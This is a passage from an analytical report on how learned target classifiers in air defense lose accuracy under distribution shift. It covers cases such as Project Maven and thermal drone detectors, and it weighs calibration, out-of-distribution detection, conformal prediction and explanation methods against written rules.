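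Older methods had similar problems. The methods in Schumacher's papers predate today's deep networks, and they also used the background as a shortcut. *CROF-Net*, a recent study of range profiles, describes early classifiers with hand-designed features as poor at generalizing, but this comes from its review of past work, not from a measured result. Matching a profile against a stored library is also sensitive to angle. *Non-Cooperative Target Recognition by Means of Singular Value Decomposition* notes that the library must already contain the aircraft at a similar angle and with similar pods and missiles attached.

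For a simple enough rule, though, people can calculate the loss in advance. For example, a length test might rule out the label "missile" for anything that appears at least 8 meters long. A 15-meter jet with a 10-meter wingspan looks shorter as it turns away from the line to the radar, but its wings also spread out along that line. The shortest it can appear is about 8.3 meters, at 56 degrees, so the test rules out "missile" at every angle. If the wingtips reflect too weakly to show up, the jet appears shorter than 8 meters beyond 58 degrees, and the test no longer rules out "missile". Neither calculation needs test data or depends on the ground under the jet. Jamming can still defeat the test, because a jammer that adds a false echo 10 meters behind a 4-meter missile would make it look long enough to pass as a jet.

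Rules can also degrade far more than the networks did in the jamming test. The earlier estimate that the toy rule would mislabel 0.4 friendly flights during the 2003 invasion assumed that one flight in 1,000 came in through the missile region. If a new airfield behind the battery put one flight in ten in that region, the estimate would rise a hundredfold, to 41. A planner could calculate this increase from the flight plans.

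## How much learned image classifiers lose in new conditions

Air defenders also use cameras, mostly to check what a radar has found. In drone defense, a radar detects a small object, a camera turns toward it, and a person or a neural network decides whether it is a drone or a bird. Pilots and operators similarly identify crewed aircraft by looking for the outline of a known type or for national markings. Armies also search drone video and satellite pictures for missile launchers, hoping to destroy them before they fire.

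Most of these jobs need a detector, a network that draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a score. A detector can miss an object or draw a box around nothing, so "accuracy" can mean several things, and officials and journalists rarely specify which they mean.

### What a new place does to the pixels

An image network takes a grid of brightness or color values as input. Many changes in conditions alter that grid, including some a person would barely notice.

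When a distant camera looks down at 20 degrees on a side-on truck 3 meters wide and 3 meters high, the truck's side fills 73 percent of its outline and the roof fills the rest. At 80 degrees, the side fills only 15 percent, so little of the image is useful to a network that learned to recognize wheels and doors.

Altitude and distance change how many pixels the target fills. A camera with 640 pixels across a 10-degree field of view would show a 35-centimeter drone about 13 pixels wide at 100 meters, 6 at 200 meters and 1 at a kilometer. *Optimizing Data Augmentation for Real-Time Small UAV Detection* (2026) reports that most drones in the usual test images fill less than 1 percent of the frame, and that this small size removes much of their texture.

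Weather and season change how both the target and the background look. A dark tank stands out against pale sand, but snow can cover part of its outline, and fog shifts every brightness value toward the same gray. Soldiers use camouflage nets to break up a tank's outline, and losing its turret also changes its shape.

Other changes happen inside the camera. A thermal camera measures heat but usually stores it as brightness from 0 to 255. One method gives the coldest point 0 and the warmest 255, and scales the rest in proportion. If the coldest point is the sky at −10 °C and the warmest is a roof at 30 °C, a drone at 20 °C has a brightness of 191. When a chimney at 110 °C enters the frame, the drone's brightness drops to 64, although its temperature hasn't changed.

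A network can also recognize the type of a vehicle or aircraft but assign it to the wrong side. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a network that labels a friendly T-72 tank hostile because it resembles the enemy vehicles in the training data. The same could happen with aircraft, since Russia and Ukraine both fly the Su-27.

### A general's remark from 2021

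The often-quoted figure for this kind of loss comes from Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer on the U.S. Air Force staff, who described a test of an experimental target recognizer in late 2021. The original account is Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) listed in its 13 December news roundup.

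The recognizer first had to find one surface-to-surface missile viewed at a slant. Testers then switched to a different sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the recognizer was then accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its reported confidence was 90 percent. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

The drop is believable, since Shaya's radar networks did about as badly after a large change of angle, though they had to choose among 40 vehicle types. But Simpson's remark doesn't show how much a change of angle alone lowers performance, because the sensor and the number of missiles also changed. Defense One doesn't report the number of pictures, the exact score for the first sensor, or what counted as a correct answer.

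Later coverage has also made the remark sound stronger. Air Force Times wrote that the program scored about 25 percent "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test of an experimental program, and the original article doesn't say it was a field test. His remark is good evidence that a severe failure happened five years ago, but a single case is poor evidence of how often recognizers fail like that.

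### What reporters learned about Project Maven

More detail is available about Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video and later in satellite images. Much of it comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the program in 2026.

Two accounts of Maven's first trials could both be right, although they seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a claim that after a week of combat trials the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. For example, a detector that finds 80 of 100 vehicles and also draws 100 boxes around bushes and shadows has found 80 percent of the vehicles,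 but 56 percent of its boxes are wrong.

The analysts in Somalia soon stopped using the first version. The algorithm assessed each frame separately, so its boxes flickered and distracted them, Manson explained in Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026). They began using it again after an expert in drone footage worked alongside them, and it once spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human had seen.

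The program's algorithms reportedly lost accuracy in new terrain. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine in 2022, they couldn't recognize tanks, or objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent.

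York (2024), in the Kyiv Independent article *NYT*, relays separate figures from Bloomberg. Soldiers identified tanks correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, falling to 30 percent in snow. These figures are more useful than the others because they include a human score. Manson says the Maven team had struggled to test its algorithms partly because it lacked such a score.

These figures are weaker evidence than their number suggests. ARI also reports the Ukraine story, but its source is another interview with Manson, and the Bloomberg figures come from her employer. She had unusual access and interviewed hundreds of people, though Kraus wonders whether officials sometimes gave her a curated view. None of these accounts gives the number of pictures or the score threshold. The move from desert to jungle or snow also changed the targets, not just the background. The reports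 are fairly strong evidence that Maven did much worse in new places, but weak evidence for any particular percentage.

In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson describes the Americans gathering new satellite pictures of Ukraine and having companies retrain the algorithms overnight. This account gives a retraining time, which was missing from the claim that engineers can retrain a network faster than they can rewrite rules. Maven's recovery as a whole was slower. Kraus writes that by May 2022, about three months into the war, the Army corps using Maven was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine.

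That is much faster than the Army's repairs to Patriot, but the circumstances were favorable. Russian tanks were lined up on the road to Kyiv, where satellites could photograph them.

A large collection effort doesn't guarantee good results. The United States began gathering pictures of Chinese ships in 2023, and the resulting algorithm could sometimes recognize a destroyer. Manson says accuracy is still disappointing, and a drop of spray can interrupt tracking on a boat with only one camera. She also told Bateman that automatic target recognition on board drones "has not been successful".

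### Thermal drone detectors tested on each other's pictures

The best source for a controlled measurement is *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026). Lenhard, Kels and Koch of the German Aerospace Center trained copies of one detector on different sets of thermal images, then tested every copy on every set.

The CST set covers cities, mountains, jungle and water, filmed from rotating platforms and from drones. LRDDv3 shows drones in false colors, filmed from another drone. The FLIR and InfraTec sets come from two cameras that filmed the same flights in Hamburg. The table leaves out a copy that the team trained on footage from both Hamburg cameras together.

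The score is average precision, which combines the share of drones a detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct, across all confidence thresholds. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 25 percent of the area the two cover together. A perfect detector would score 100.

| Trained on | Tested on CST | Tested on FLIR | Tested on InfraTec | Tested on LRDDv3 |
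| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CST | 74.7 | 75.1 | 54.3 | 1.0 |
| FLIR | 27.7 | 62.5 | 45.9 | 0.1 |
| InfraTec | 13.1 | 61.4 | 69.0 | 9.5 |
| LRDDv3 | 42.6 | 76.4 | 61.9 | 41.8 |

The comparison between the two Hamburg cameras comes closest to isolating the effect of the sensor. The copy trained on InfraTec pictures did almost as well on FLIR pictures as the copy trained on FLIR pictures (61.4 against 62.5). But the FLIR copy scored only 45.9 on InfraTec pictures, against 69.0 for the InfraTec copy. The loss from switching cameras therefore depended heavily on which camera supplied the training data.

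Every copy trained on grayscale pictures failed almost completely on LRDDv3. At the score threshold Lenhard and colleagues used, the CST copy missed 99.9 percent of the drones, and 97.6 percent of the boxes it drew were wrong. The false colors may be the reason, but LRDDv3 also differs in viewpoint and scenery, so the team could not isolate the effect of color.

Moving to a new set did not always hurt performance. The copies trained on CST and LRDDv3 both beat the copy trained on FLIR when tested on FLIR pictures. CST has almost five times as many training pictures as FLIR, but LRDDv3 has fewer than FLIR, so the number of pictures can't fully explain the result. The Hamburg training pictures come from a harbor and the test pictures from a university campus, so even the "same set" figure for FLIR includes a change of place.

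The CST copy also missed 53.7 percent of the drones in its own test images. Most of them were small, and the miss rate depended strongly on the background.

| Condition in the CST test pictures | Drones missed |
| --- | --- |
| Over water | 11.9% |
| Against sky | 22.2% |
| Mountains | 51.1% |
| Jungle | 58.2% |
| Buildings | 64.3% |
| Urban areas | 67.8% |
| Drone smaller than about 8 by 8 pixels | 70.5% |
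| Drone between about 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 pixels | 34.3% |
| Drone close to the temperature of its surroundings | 65.3% |
| Drone clearly warmer or cooler than its surroundings | 37.7% |

Some of these losses would also affect a written rule. A rule that detects objects by their being warmer than their surroundings fails when the temperatures match. The rows don't measure separate causes, because the conditions overlap. A small drone, for example, is more likely to be far away and low over a city.

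A detector that misses a drone in one frame may still find it in another. CST has 25 frames a second, and if misses were independent, the chance of missing a drone in all 25 would be less than one in five million. But misses cluster. In one Hamburg sequence, a detector lost a drone after the camera changed its contrast, much like the chimney example, and didn't find it again in the following frames although it was still visible. A system that tracks objects over time would recover some of these losses, but the study did not measure how many.

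The share of false alarms is lower in the test than it would be in service. Only 3 percent of the CST copy's boxes on CST were wrong, or about 1.4 false boxes per 100 frames, but the set contains roughly one drone per frame. If only one frame in 1,000 contained a drone and false boxes came at the same rate, about 97 percent of the boxes would be wrong.

The detector drew some of its false boxes around aircraft, which it labeled drones, and others around stray characters of text that the camera had printed on the picture. Like the radar networks that recognized the ground under a vehicle, the detector seems to have learned something that happened to appear with drones in its training pictures.

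### Pictures taken from the air

Detectors on drones have a related problem, because researchers built many of them using ground-level photographs. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey, reports that one standard detector lost 50 percent of its performance on aerial pictures and another lost 30 percent. The survey attributes the losses to altitude and camera characteristics.

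Part of that drop may come from the difficulty of the pictures rather than their novelty. In *Visual Prototype Conditioned Focal Region Generation for UAV-Based Object Detection* (2026), a detector trained on VisDrone, one of the same aerial sets, still scored only 24.5 on a strict version of average precision. Adding artificial pictures generated from a different aerial set raised the score to 24.8. This gain is much smaller than the losses in the survey, though the paper describes it as clear.

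Synthetic images haven't solved the problem for drone detection either. *SimD3* (2026), which presents a synthetic drone dataset, tested two detectors on two datasets of real images that were new to them. A modified detector beat the standard one on both, but transfer remained "challenging", and both detectors failed when the drone filled very few pixels.

### Would a larger pretrained model lose less?

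Making the network bigger did not help much in the thermal tests. Lenhard and colleagues trained seven networks on CST, with 3.2 to 43.7 million weights, and their scores ranged from 64.8 to 75.9. One with 9.4 million weights scored 74.2, while the largest scored 74.7. The largest network's score on CST ranged from 13.1 to 74.7 depending on its training data.

But all seven started from random weights. Companies now pretrain much larger vision models on huge collections of ordinary photographs, which include snow, jungle and odd camera angles. Such a model might therefore need fewer military pictures to work well in a new place. The thermal tests didn't include one and the Maven reports don't describe one, so neither shows how much it would reduce the loss.

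These models may perform less well than their size suggests, because ordinary photo collections contain few thermal images and a drone 6 pixels wide has hardly any shape to recognize. In Shaya's radar tests, the network pretrained on radar images did worse in new scenes than the one pretrained on photographs.

Repeating the thermal experiment with a large pretrained model, using the same training pictures and tests, could settle much of this. Researchers would have to check that none of the test pictures were in the model's pretraining data, because otherwise a high score might only mean that the model had been trained on them. Such overlap is hard to rule out for public datasets, which anyone can download.

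## Whether a learned classifier can signal that it is out of its depth

General Simpson's missile recognizer reported 90 percent confidence when it was right only about a quarter of the time. If its confidence had dropped along with its accuracy, an operator could have set it aside. Advocates of learned classifiers can propose a remedy for distribution shift in which the classifier abstains on unfamiliar inputs and a person or another sensor takes over. This works only if some number the network produces reliably changes when its inputs become unfamiliar.

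### Calibration error

To measure how far a classifier's confidence differs from how often it is right, engineers run it on labeled examples, sort the results into bins by confidence, and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

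Here n_b is the number of examples in bin b and N is the total. The table shows an invented test on 1,000 tracks.

| Confidence | Tracks | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.035 |

The contributions add up to 0.06, so the stated confidence is off by six percentage points on average, and in this case always too high. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) compares methods for estimating uncertainty and reports errors of 0.044 to 0.102 for standard methods and 0.010 for its own.

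A low calibration error doesn't make a classifier useful. The network that labels every track from 2003 an aircraft would have a calibration error of almost zero if its confidence were always 99.98 percent.

### Temperature scaling

The cheapest repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, in which engineers divide every number z from the network's last layer by one constant, T, before applying the softmax formula:

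p_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ e^(z_j / T)

A temperature T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. Engineers choose the T that gives the smallest average penalty on labeled examples held out of training. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the predicted labels and accuracy stay the same.

With two classes, a temperature of 1.42 lowers a confidence of 0.97 to 0.92, 0.80 to 0.73 and 0.60 to 0.57. If every track in the table had its row's average confidence, this scaling would reduce the calibration error from 0.06 to less than 0.01.

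But suppose the battery moves, and the network is right on only 60 percent of the tracks in the bottom row. Their scaled confidence is still 0.92, because nothing in the formula depends on where the battery is. The right T would be about 8.6, but engineers can't find it without labeled tracks from the new place. If accuracy fell to 25 percent, as in Simpson's test, no T would lower the confidence enough, since the higher of two probabilities can't go below 0.5. Correcting the scores for a new mix of threats and friendly aircraft doesn't help either, because that correction assumes that each class still looks as it did in training.

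### No room for "none of these"

Because softmax scores add up to one, a network trained only on missiles and jets must split all the probability between them, even when the object is a weather balloon. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, describe the resulting confidence as a relative score, which measures which known class fits best even if none fits well. Shaya's radar networks made a related error when they classified vehicles with missing views as types they had learned better.

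In open-set recognition, a classifier must correctly label every type in its training data and label everything else "unknown". *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) states this requirement formally for recognizing drones by their radio signals.

An input can be unfamiliar because the object is new or because a known object looks different. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets a kangaroo, an object missing from its training data, and contrasts this with ordinary objects in different light or weather. In air defense, a crew would want the classifier to label an enemy's new drone "unknown" but still correctly label a friendly jet seen from an unusual angle.

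### Three scores for familiarity

Out-of-distribution detection gives each input a familiarity score, and the classifier abstains if the score falls below a threshold. The methods differ in how they calculate the score.

The simplest score is the highest class probability. Suppose the last layer outputs 8 for missile and 4 for aircraft on one track, and 2 and −2 on another. The difference is 4 in each case, so softmax gives both tracks a 0.98 probability of "missile", which passes a threshold of 0.9.

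The energy score keeps the overall size of the numbers, which softmax discards:

E = −ln Σ e^(z_i)

Botschen (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, explains that energy is low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. A track with last-layer outputs of 8 and 4 has an energy of −8.02, and a track with outputs of 2 and −2 has an energy of −2.02, so a threshold of −5 would accept the first and flag the second. This relies on familiar patterns producing large outputs, but an unfamiliar object can produce them too.

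A distance score compares inputs using the network's second-to-last layer, which represents each one as a long list of numbers called features. Rainey and colleagues, whose networks had 256 features, computed these lists for the training examples, scaled each list, as a vector, to length one, and measured the distance from each example to its nearest neighbor. They set the threshold at the distance that 99 percent of the examples did not exceed, and flagged a new picture if it was farther than that from the nearest training example. This setting should flag about 1 percent of familiar inputs.

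Other distance scores compare an input with the center of each class. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, start from the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the input's features, μ is the class average, and Σ is a matrix that describes how much the features vary. If a class typically varies by 5 along one feature and by 0.5 along another, an input 5 from the average along the first feature has a distance of 1, while an input 2 from the average along the second has a distance of 4. A few odd training examples can inflate the estimated variation in one direction, which makes unfamiliar inputs in that direction look normal. Guo and colleagues correct for this by adjusting the matrix for each new input.

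### Two measures of a detector

The detection curve plots the share of familiar inputs the detector accepts against the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts as the threshold varies. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. This area is 100 percent for a perfect detector and 50 percent for guessing.

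The false-alarm rate at 95 percent detection describes performance at a single threshold. Some researchers set that threshold to accept 95 percent of familiar inputs and report the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts, which is the share of unknown objects that a crew would not be warned about. Others set it to flag 95 percent of unfamiliar inputs and report the share of familiar inputs it also flags, which indicates how much needless work the crew would get.

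### Radar targets

At the U.S. Air Force's research laboratory, Inkawhich (2023) tested how well a classifier could detect unknown objects, using the MSTAR radar images, in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*. In each trial, he trained a network on seven of the ten vehicles, with one to 25 images of each, and used the other three as unknowns. He also used simulated vehicles, random noise and handwritten digits for the same purpose. The detector scored each image by the network's highest class probability after temperature scaling.

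Inkawhich trained some networks on the seven vehicles alone. For others, he used outlier exposure: he added about 100,000 unlabeled radar images, mostly of ships, and penalized the network for giving the seven classes unequal probabilities on any of those images. The table gives the area under the detection curve with 25 images per vehicle, averaged over 250 runs.

| Unknown input | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
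| --- | --- | --- |
| The three other MSTAR vehicles | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 52.5% | 87.2% |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 68.3% | 97.3% |
| Random noise | 21.3% | 99.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2% | 95.8% |

After ordinary training, the network usually gave random noise a higher familiarity score than the vehicles it had trained on. Inkawhich found this surprising and left it for later work. Outlier exposure almost eliminated the problem but barely helped the network detect the three held-out vehicles. With a single training image of each known vehicle, the network detected the held-out ones little better than guessing, at 54 percent with ordinary training and 56 percent with outlier exposure.

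*Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments* (Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues, 2021) strengthens outlier exposure by altering the outlier images during training to make them harder to reject. This nearly doubled detection performance in key settings. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Learning from the Deployment Environment* (Inkawhich, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that tens or hundreds of samples from the place of use could drastically improve detection of similar-looking unknowns. An air-defense battery could collect such samples of local birds and civilian aircraft, but not of a missile that the enemy hasn't fired yet.

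The most worrying result in Inkawhich's 2023 study is that vehicles from the network's training list got familiarity scores about as low as those of unknown vehicles when they were shown at a 30-degree angle instead of 15. A threshold strict enough to catch the unknown vehicles would also flag most of the known ones at the new angle, and a looser threshold would let many unknown vehicles through. If the same happened in air defense, a battery that had just moved could not tell from the score whether it was looking at a new type of enemy aircraft or a friendly jet seen from an unfamiliar angle.

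Rainey and colleagues got a similar result with their distance score. It flagged every photograph of a small household object and every image of random noise. But it also flagged 16 to 32 percent of the real radar images taken at familiar angles, depending on which of four networks they used, although they had set it to flag 1 percent. The networks had trained on simulated images, so the real ones were unfamiliar in some sense, but they still labeled 52 to 78 percent of the flagged radar images correctly.

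The most accurate of the four networks mislabeled 172 of the 1,345 images. Abstaining on the 432 images that the detector flagged would have avoided 96 of these errors but also discarded 336 correct labels. The detector missed the other 76 errors. At the steeper 30-degree angle, someone who compared the networks only by the share of images flagged would have trusted the least accurate network over the most accurate. The detector flagged 88 percent of the images for the least accurate network, which labeled 26 percent correctly, and 96 percent for the most accurate, which labeled 81 percent correctly.

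According to *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024), engineers usually tune the threshold for flagging unfamiliar targets in advance on a few test samples, and it becomes less accurate as the detector meets more new kinds of target.

### Aircraft that look alike

None of those radar tests used aircraft. *Establishing baselines and introducing TernaryMixOE for fine-grained out-of-distribution detection* (Fleischmann, Bennette and Inkawhich, 2023) used photographs of aircraft taken from the ground. The study held out some aircraft types at three levels of similarity, trained networks on the rest, and measured how well the networks detected the missing types. The false-alarm rates in the table are at 95 percent detection.

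| Held out of training | Area, highest probability | False-alarm rate, highest probability | Area, energy | False-alarm rate, energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole manufacturers, such as de Havilland | 89.1% | 32.6% | 88.4% | 42.1% |
| Families, such as the Airbus A340 | 88.4% | 38.9% | 83.2% | 63.0% |
| Single variants, such as the Boeing 737-400 | 75.4% | 68.3% | 68.2% | 84.7% |

With known aircraft as the positives, as in Inkawhich's radar study, a threshold that accepted 95 percent of them would also accept 68 percent of the unseen variants. The network that used the highest probability still labeled 92 percent of known aircraft correctly. The energy network did worse at detection, even though it had also trained on a large set of outlier photographs. The study's best result on unseen variants was an area of 80.8 percent and a false-alarm rate of 49.9 percent.

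Outlier exposure perfectly separated unseen aircraft from photographs of dogs, cars and scenery. Fleischmann and colleagues suggest using two thresholds so that the detector can distinguish known aircraft, unfamiliar aircraft and things that aren't aircraft. A radar crew would also benefit from this three-way split, since an unfamiliar fighter and a flock of birds need very different responses.

Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on 50 aircraft variants, tested it on 50 others, and looked only at the unseen aircraft that it labeled with a confidence of at least 0.9. The detector based on the classifier's highest class probability accepted 87 percent of them as known, and the energy detector accepted 98 percent. Selecting high-confidence inputs makes the first detector look worse than it is, because a detector that relies on confidence is almost bound to accept them. In a similar test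 with birds, the same detector accepted 44 percent of the high-confidence unknowns but only 16 percent of all unknowns. The errors on high-confidence unknowns still matter because a crew is most likely to act on a high-confidence label.

When Chen and colleagues replaced an older network with a much stronger pretrained one, the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and labeled correctly rose from 10 to 50 percent. But the share of high-confidence unknowns that it accepted also rose, from 48 to 87 percent. Their own method, which checks whether the predicted class has enough similar training examples, reduced that share to 7 percent. It also rejected 70 percent of the known aircraft, so a crew using it would have to examine most of the ordinary traffic.

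### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of a single one and guarantees how often the set contains the right label, however bad the network is.

If a commander wants the set of labels to include the correct one 95 percent of the time, engineers take 999 labeled tracks that they didn't use in training. For each track, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label. They then take the 950th smallest result, because 95 percent of (999 + 1) is 950. If that value is 0.70, the set for a new track includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. A track with 0.55 for missile and 0.45 for aircraft gets both labels and goes to the crew. A track with 0.94 for missile gets only "missile".

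The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new track could equally well have been any of the 1,000. Its value is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 95 percent chance of being among the lowest 950. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. The toy learned function gives the jet hurrying home with a dead transponder about 0.88 for missile and 0.12 for aircraft, so the jet's set wrongly contains only "missile". The guarantee allows for one such error in 20 tracks. If such jets made up 30 percent of the traffic at a new base, at least 30 percent of the sets would be wrong, and nothing in the sets would reveal the errors.

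The guarantee is also an average over all tracks, so where missiles are as rare as in 2003, a method that never included "missile" would still meet it. Engineers can avoid this by calibrating separately on missiles, but nine recorded missiles support a guarantee of at most 90 percent, and a 99 percent guarantee requires 99 missiles.

In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) trains networks to assign belief to sets of classes, so a network can support "missile or aircraft" without dividing its support between the two. Manchingal reports better out-of-distribution detection than with traditional methods, but if an object is of an entirely new kind, no set of known classes contains the right label.

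### How many tracks the crew would get

Every friendly track the detector flags takes up crew time. Suppose a crew needs one minute for each, about as long as the crew that shot down the Tornado had, according to the British account. The table uses the average of 57 coalition sorties an hour in 2003 and the 6,500 tracks an hour at the quietest Gamekeeper site.

| Share of harmless tracks flagged | Work with 57 tracks an hour | Work with 6,500 tracks an hour |
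| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | under 1 minute an hour | 65 minutes, or 1 person without breaks |
| 5% | 3 minutes an hour | 325 minutes, or 5 to 6 people |
| 16% | 9 minutes an hour | 1,040 minutes, or 17 people |
| 32% | 18 minutes an hour | 2,080 minutes, or 35 people |

The 5 percent row matches a threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar inputs, and the bottom two rows use the lowest and highest shares of real images that Rainey and colleagues' detector flagged. A crew watching for missiles could handle any of these rates, but a crew looking for drones would have to examine only the tracks that threatened something. If one track in 50 was heading for the defended site, the 2,080 cases an hour would fall to about 42.

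If 18 cases an hour arrived at random, about 30 percent would come while the crew was still busy with another. Returning strike aircraft arrive in groups, which would raise that share. The system also needs a default for tracks that nobody has looked at yet. Holding fire by default protects friendly aircraft but delays the shot at a real missile.

The extra checks would not necessarily catch the unfamiliar types. If the figures for unseen aircraft variants applied to radar, the crew at the drone site would check 325 familiar tracks an hour, and the detector would still accept about two thirds of the unfamiliar types without alerting the crew.

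### Rules with an "unknown" outcome

A written rule can signal doubt only if its author included an outcome for doubt. The toy rule has two outcomes, "missile" and "not a missile", so it gives the slow radar-homing drone the same "not a missile" label as a parked truck.

A programmer could add a second rule for aircraft, for example anything that flies at 60 to 700 m/s and descends at no more than 100 m/s. A track could then satisfy the missile rule, the aircraft rule, both or neither. The slow drone flies at 50 m/s and satisfies neither, so the computer would label it "unknown". The returning jet with the dead transponder satisfies both, so the computer would refer it to the crew instead of labeling it a missile.

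This would add almost no work. Under the invented rates used earlier, only about 0.4 friendly flights in the whole invasion would have been silent and on a missile-like path. But it would make the crew's response to some real missiles harder. Of the three missiles in the earlier table of thresholds, only the one in a steep dive would get a definite "missile" label. The other two also satisfy the aircraft rule, so the crew would have to judge them before firing.

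Patriot's software already had an "unknown" label for identification in 1987, but no public account seems to describe a similar label for its missile classification. An "unknown" label also needs a procedure for handling the tracks that receive it. The cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at returning friendly jets even though they were tagged "unknown".

People who write rules can provide outcomes only for the kinds of doubt they have thought of. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) points out the same limit for networks trained with an extra "other" class, because nobody can collect examples of every possible unknown object. A new cruise missile that flew at an airliner's speed and height would satisfy only the aircraft rule and be labeled an aircraft. A distance score based on its radar echo might flag it, but engineers could not say how likely that was without recordings of that missile.

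## Whether a learned classifier's failures can be explained and bounded

If Patriot had classified tracks in 2003 with a neural network trained on radar echoes, and the network had labeled the Tornado a missile with high confidence, an accident board could have replayed the recorded echo and gotten the same label. The replay would not have shown which other jets were at risk of being mislabeled the following night.

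Explaining one of the toy rule's failures also helps predict others, because a planner can search the schedule for other flights that would pass the same tests. A board investigating a network's failure would want an explanation that could also predict which jet the network would misclassify next.

### Heat maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affect the network's score for a label. The simplest kind shows how much the score would change if each pixel, or each number in a radar echo, changed slightly. For the toy learned function, these values are the weights, such as 0.02 for each extra m/s of speed. In a deep network they vary with the input, so a computer has to calculate them for each input by working back through the layers.

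Grad-CAM, a popular variant, does this for one of the network's last layers, where the image is reduced to a coarse grid. Shaya reports that Heiligers and Huizing applied it in 2018 to a network that classified 97.6 percent of MSTAR vehicle images correctly. They found that the network relied on clutter, the echoes from the surrounding ground, for six of the ten vehicle types.

### Shares of the score

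A Shapley value puts a number on each region's contribution. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the players are regions of the picture, and the winnings are the score for the correct label:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here, n is the number of regions, S is any group of regions that excludes region i, and v(S) is the score when only the regions in S keep their real pixels. The result is the average amount region i adds to the score over every order in which the regions could appear.

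In an invented example, a picture has two regions, vehicle and clutter. The classifier's score is 0 with both blanked out, 4 with only the vehicle showing, 3 with only the clutter showing, and 9 with both. The vehicle adds 4 if it appears first and 6 if it appears second, so its value is the average, 5. The clutter adds 3 if it appears first and 5 if it appears second, so its value is 4, or 44 percent of the total.

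In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) calculated how much the vehicle, its shadow and the clutter each contributed to the scores of eight networks trained on MSTAR. The clutter's share ranged from 27 to 50 percent. The network with the largest clutter share also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2 percent, and the vehicle contributed 27 percent of its score.

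Li and colleagues also identified a cause. In MSTAR, the ratio of a vehicle's brightness to that of the ground around it differs between vehicle types but is similar in the training and test images, so a network can use it to tell the types apart. When they randomized this ratio, clutter contributed less to the classification, though networks with many weights still used the texture of the ground. This finding is close to what an accident board needs, because it gives the board something to check at the next site.

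*Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022), however, reached the opposite conclusion about the same dataset. It applied Grad-CAM and two other explanation methods to an MSTAR network and reported that clutter "plays no role". The two networks may really have differed in their use of clutter, but a board that had only one of these reports couldn't tell whether the finding came from the network or from the explanation method.

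### How explanations mislead

The Shapley share depends on what replaces the hidden pixels. If filling them with noise instead of black changed the four scores in the example to 1, 6, 2 and 9, the clutter's value would drop to 2 and its share to 25 percent, although the network and the picture would be the same. Li and colleagues used noise because radar shadows are already dark. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) reports a clutter share of up to 56 percent in a test with a change of scene and describes the measure as a rough estimate.

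A heat map that explains a network should change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing trained networks' weights with random ones and by training networks on random labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed, and the others produced much the same maps whether or not the network had learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of tasks caused part of this result, so some of the methods may be better than they looked.

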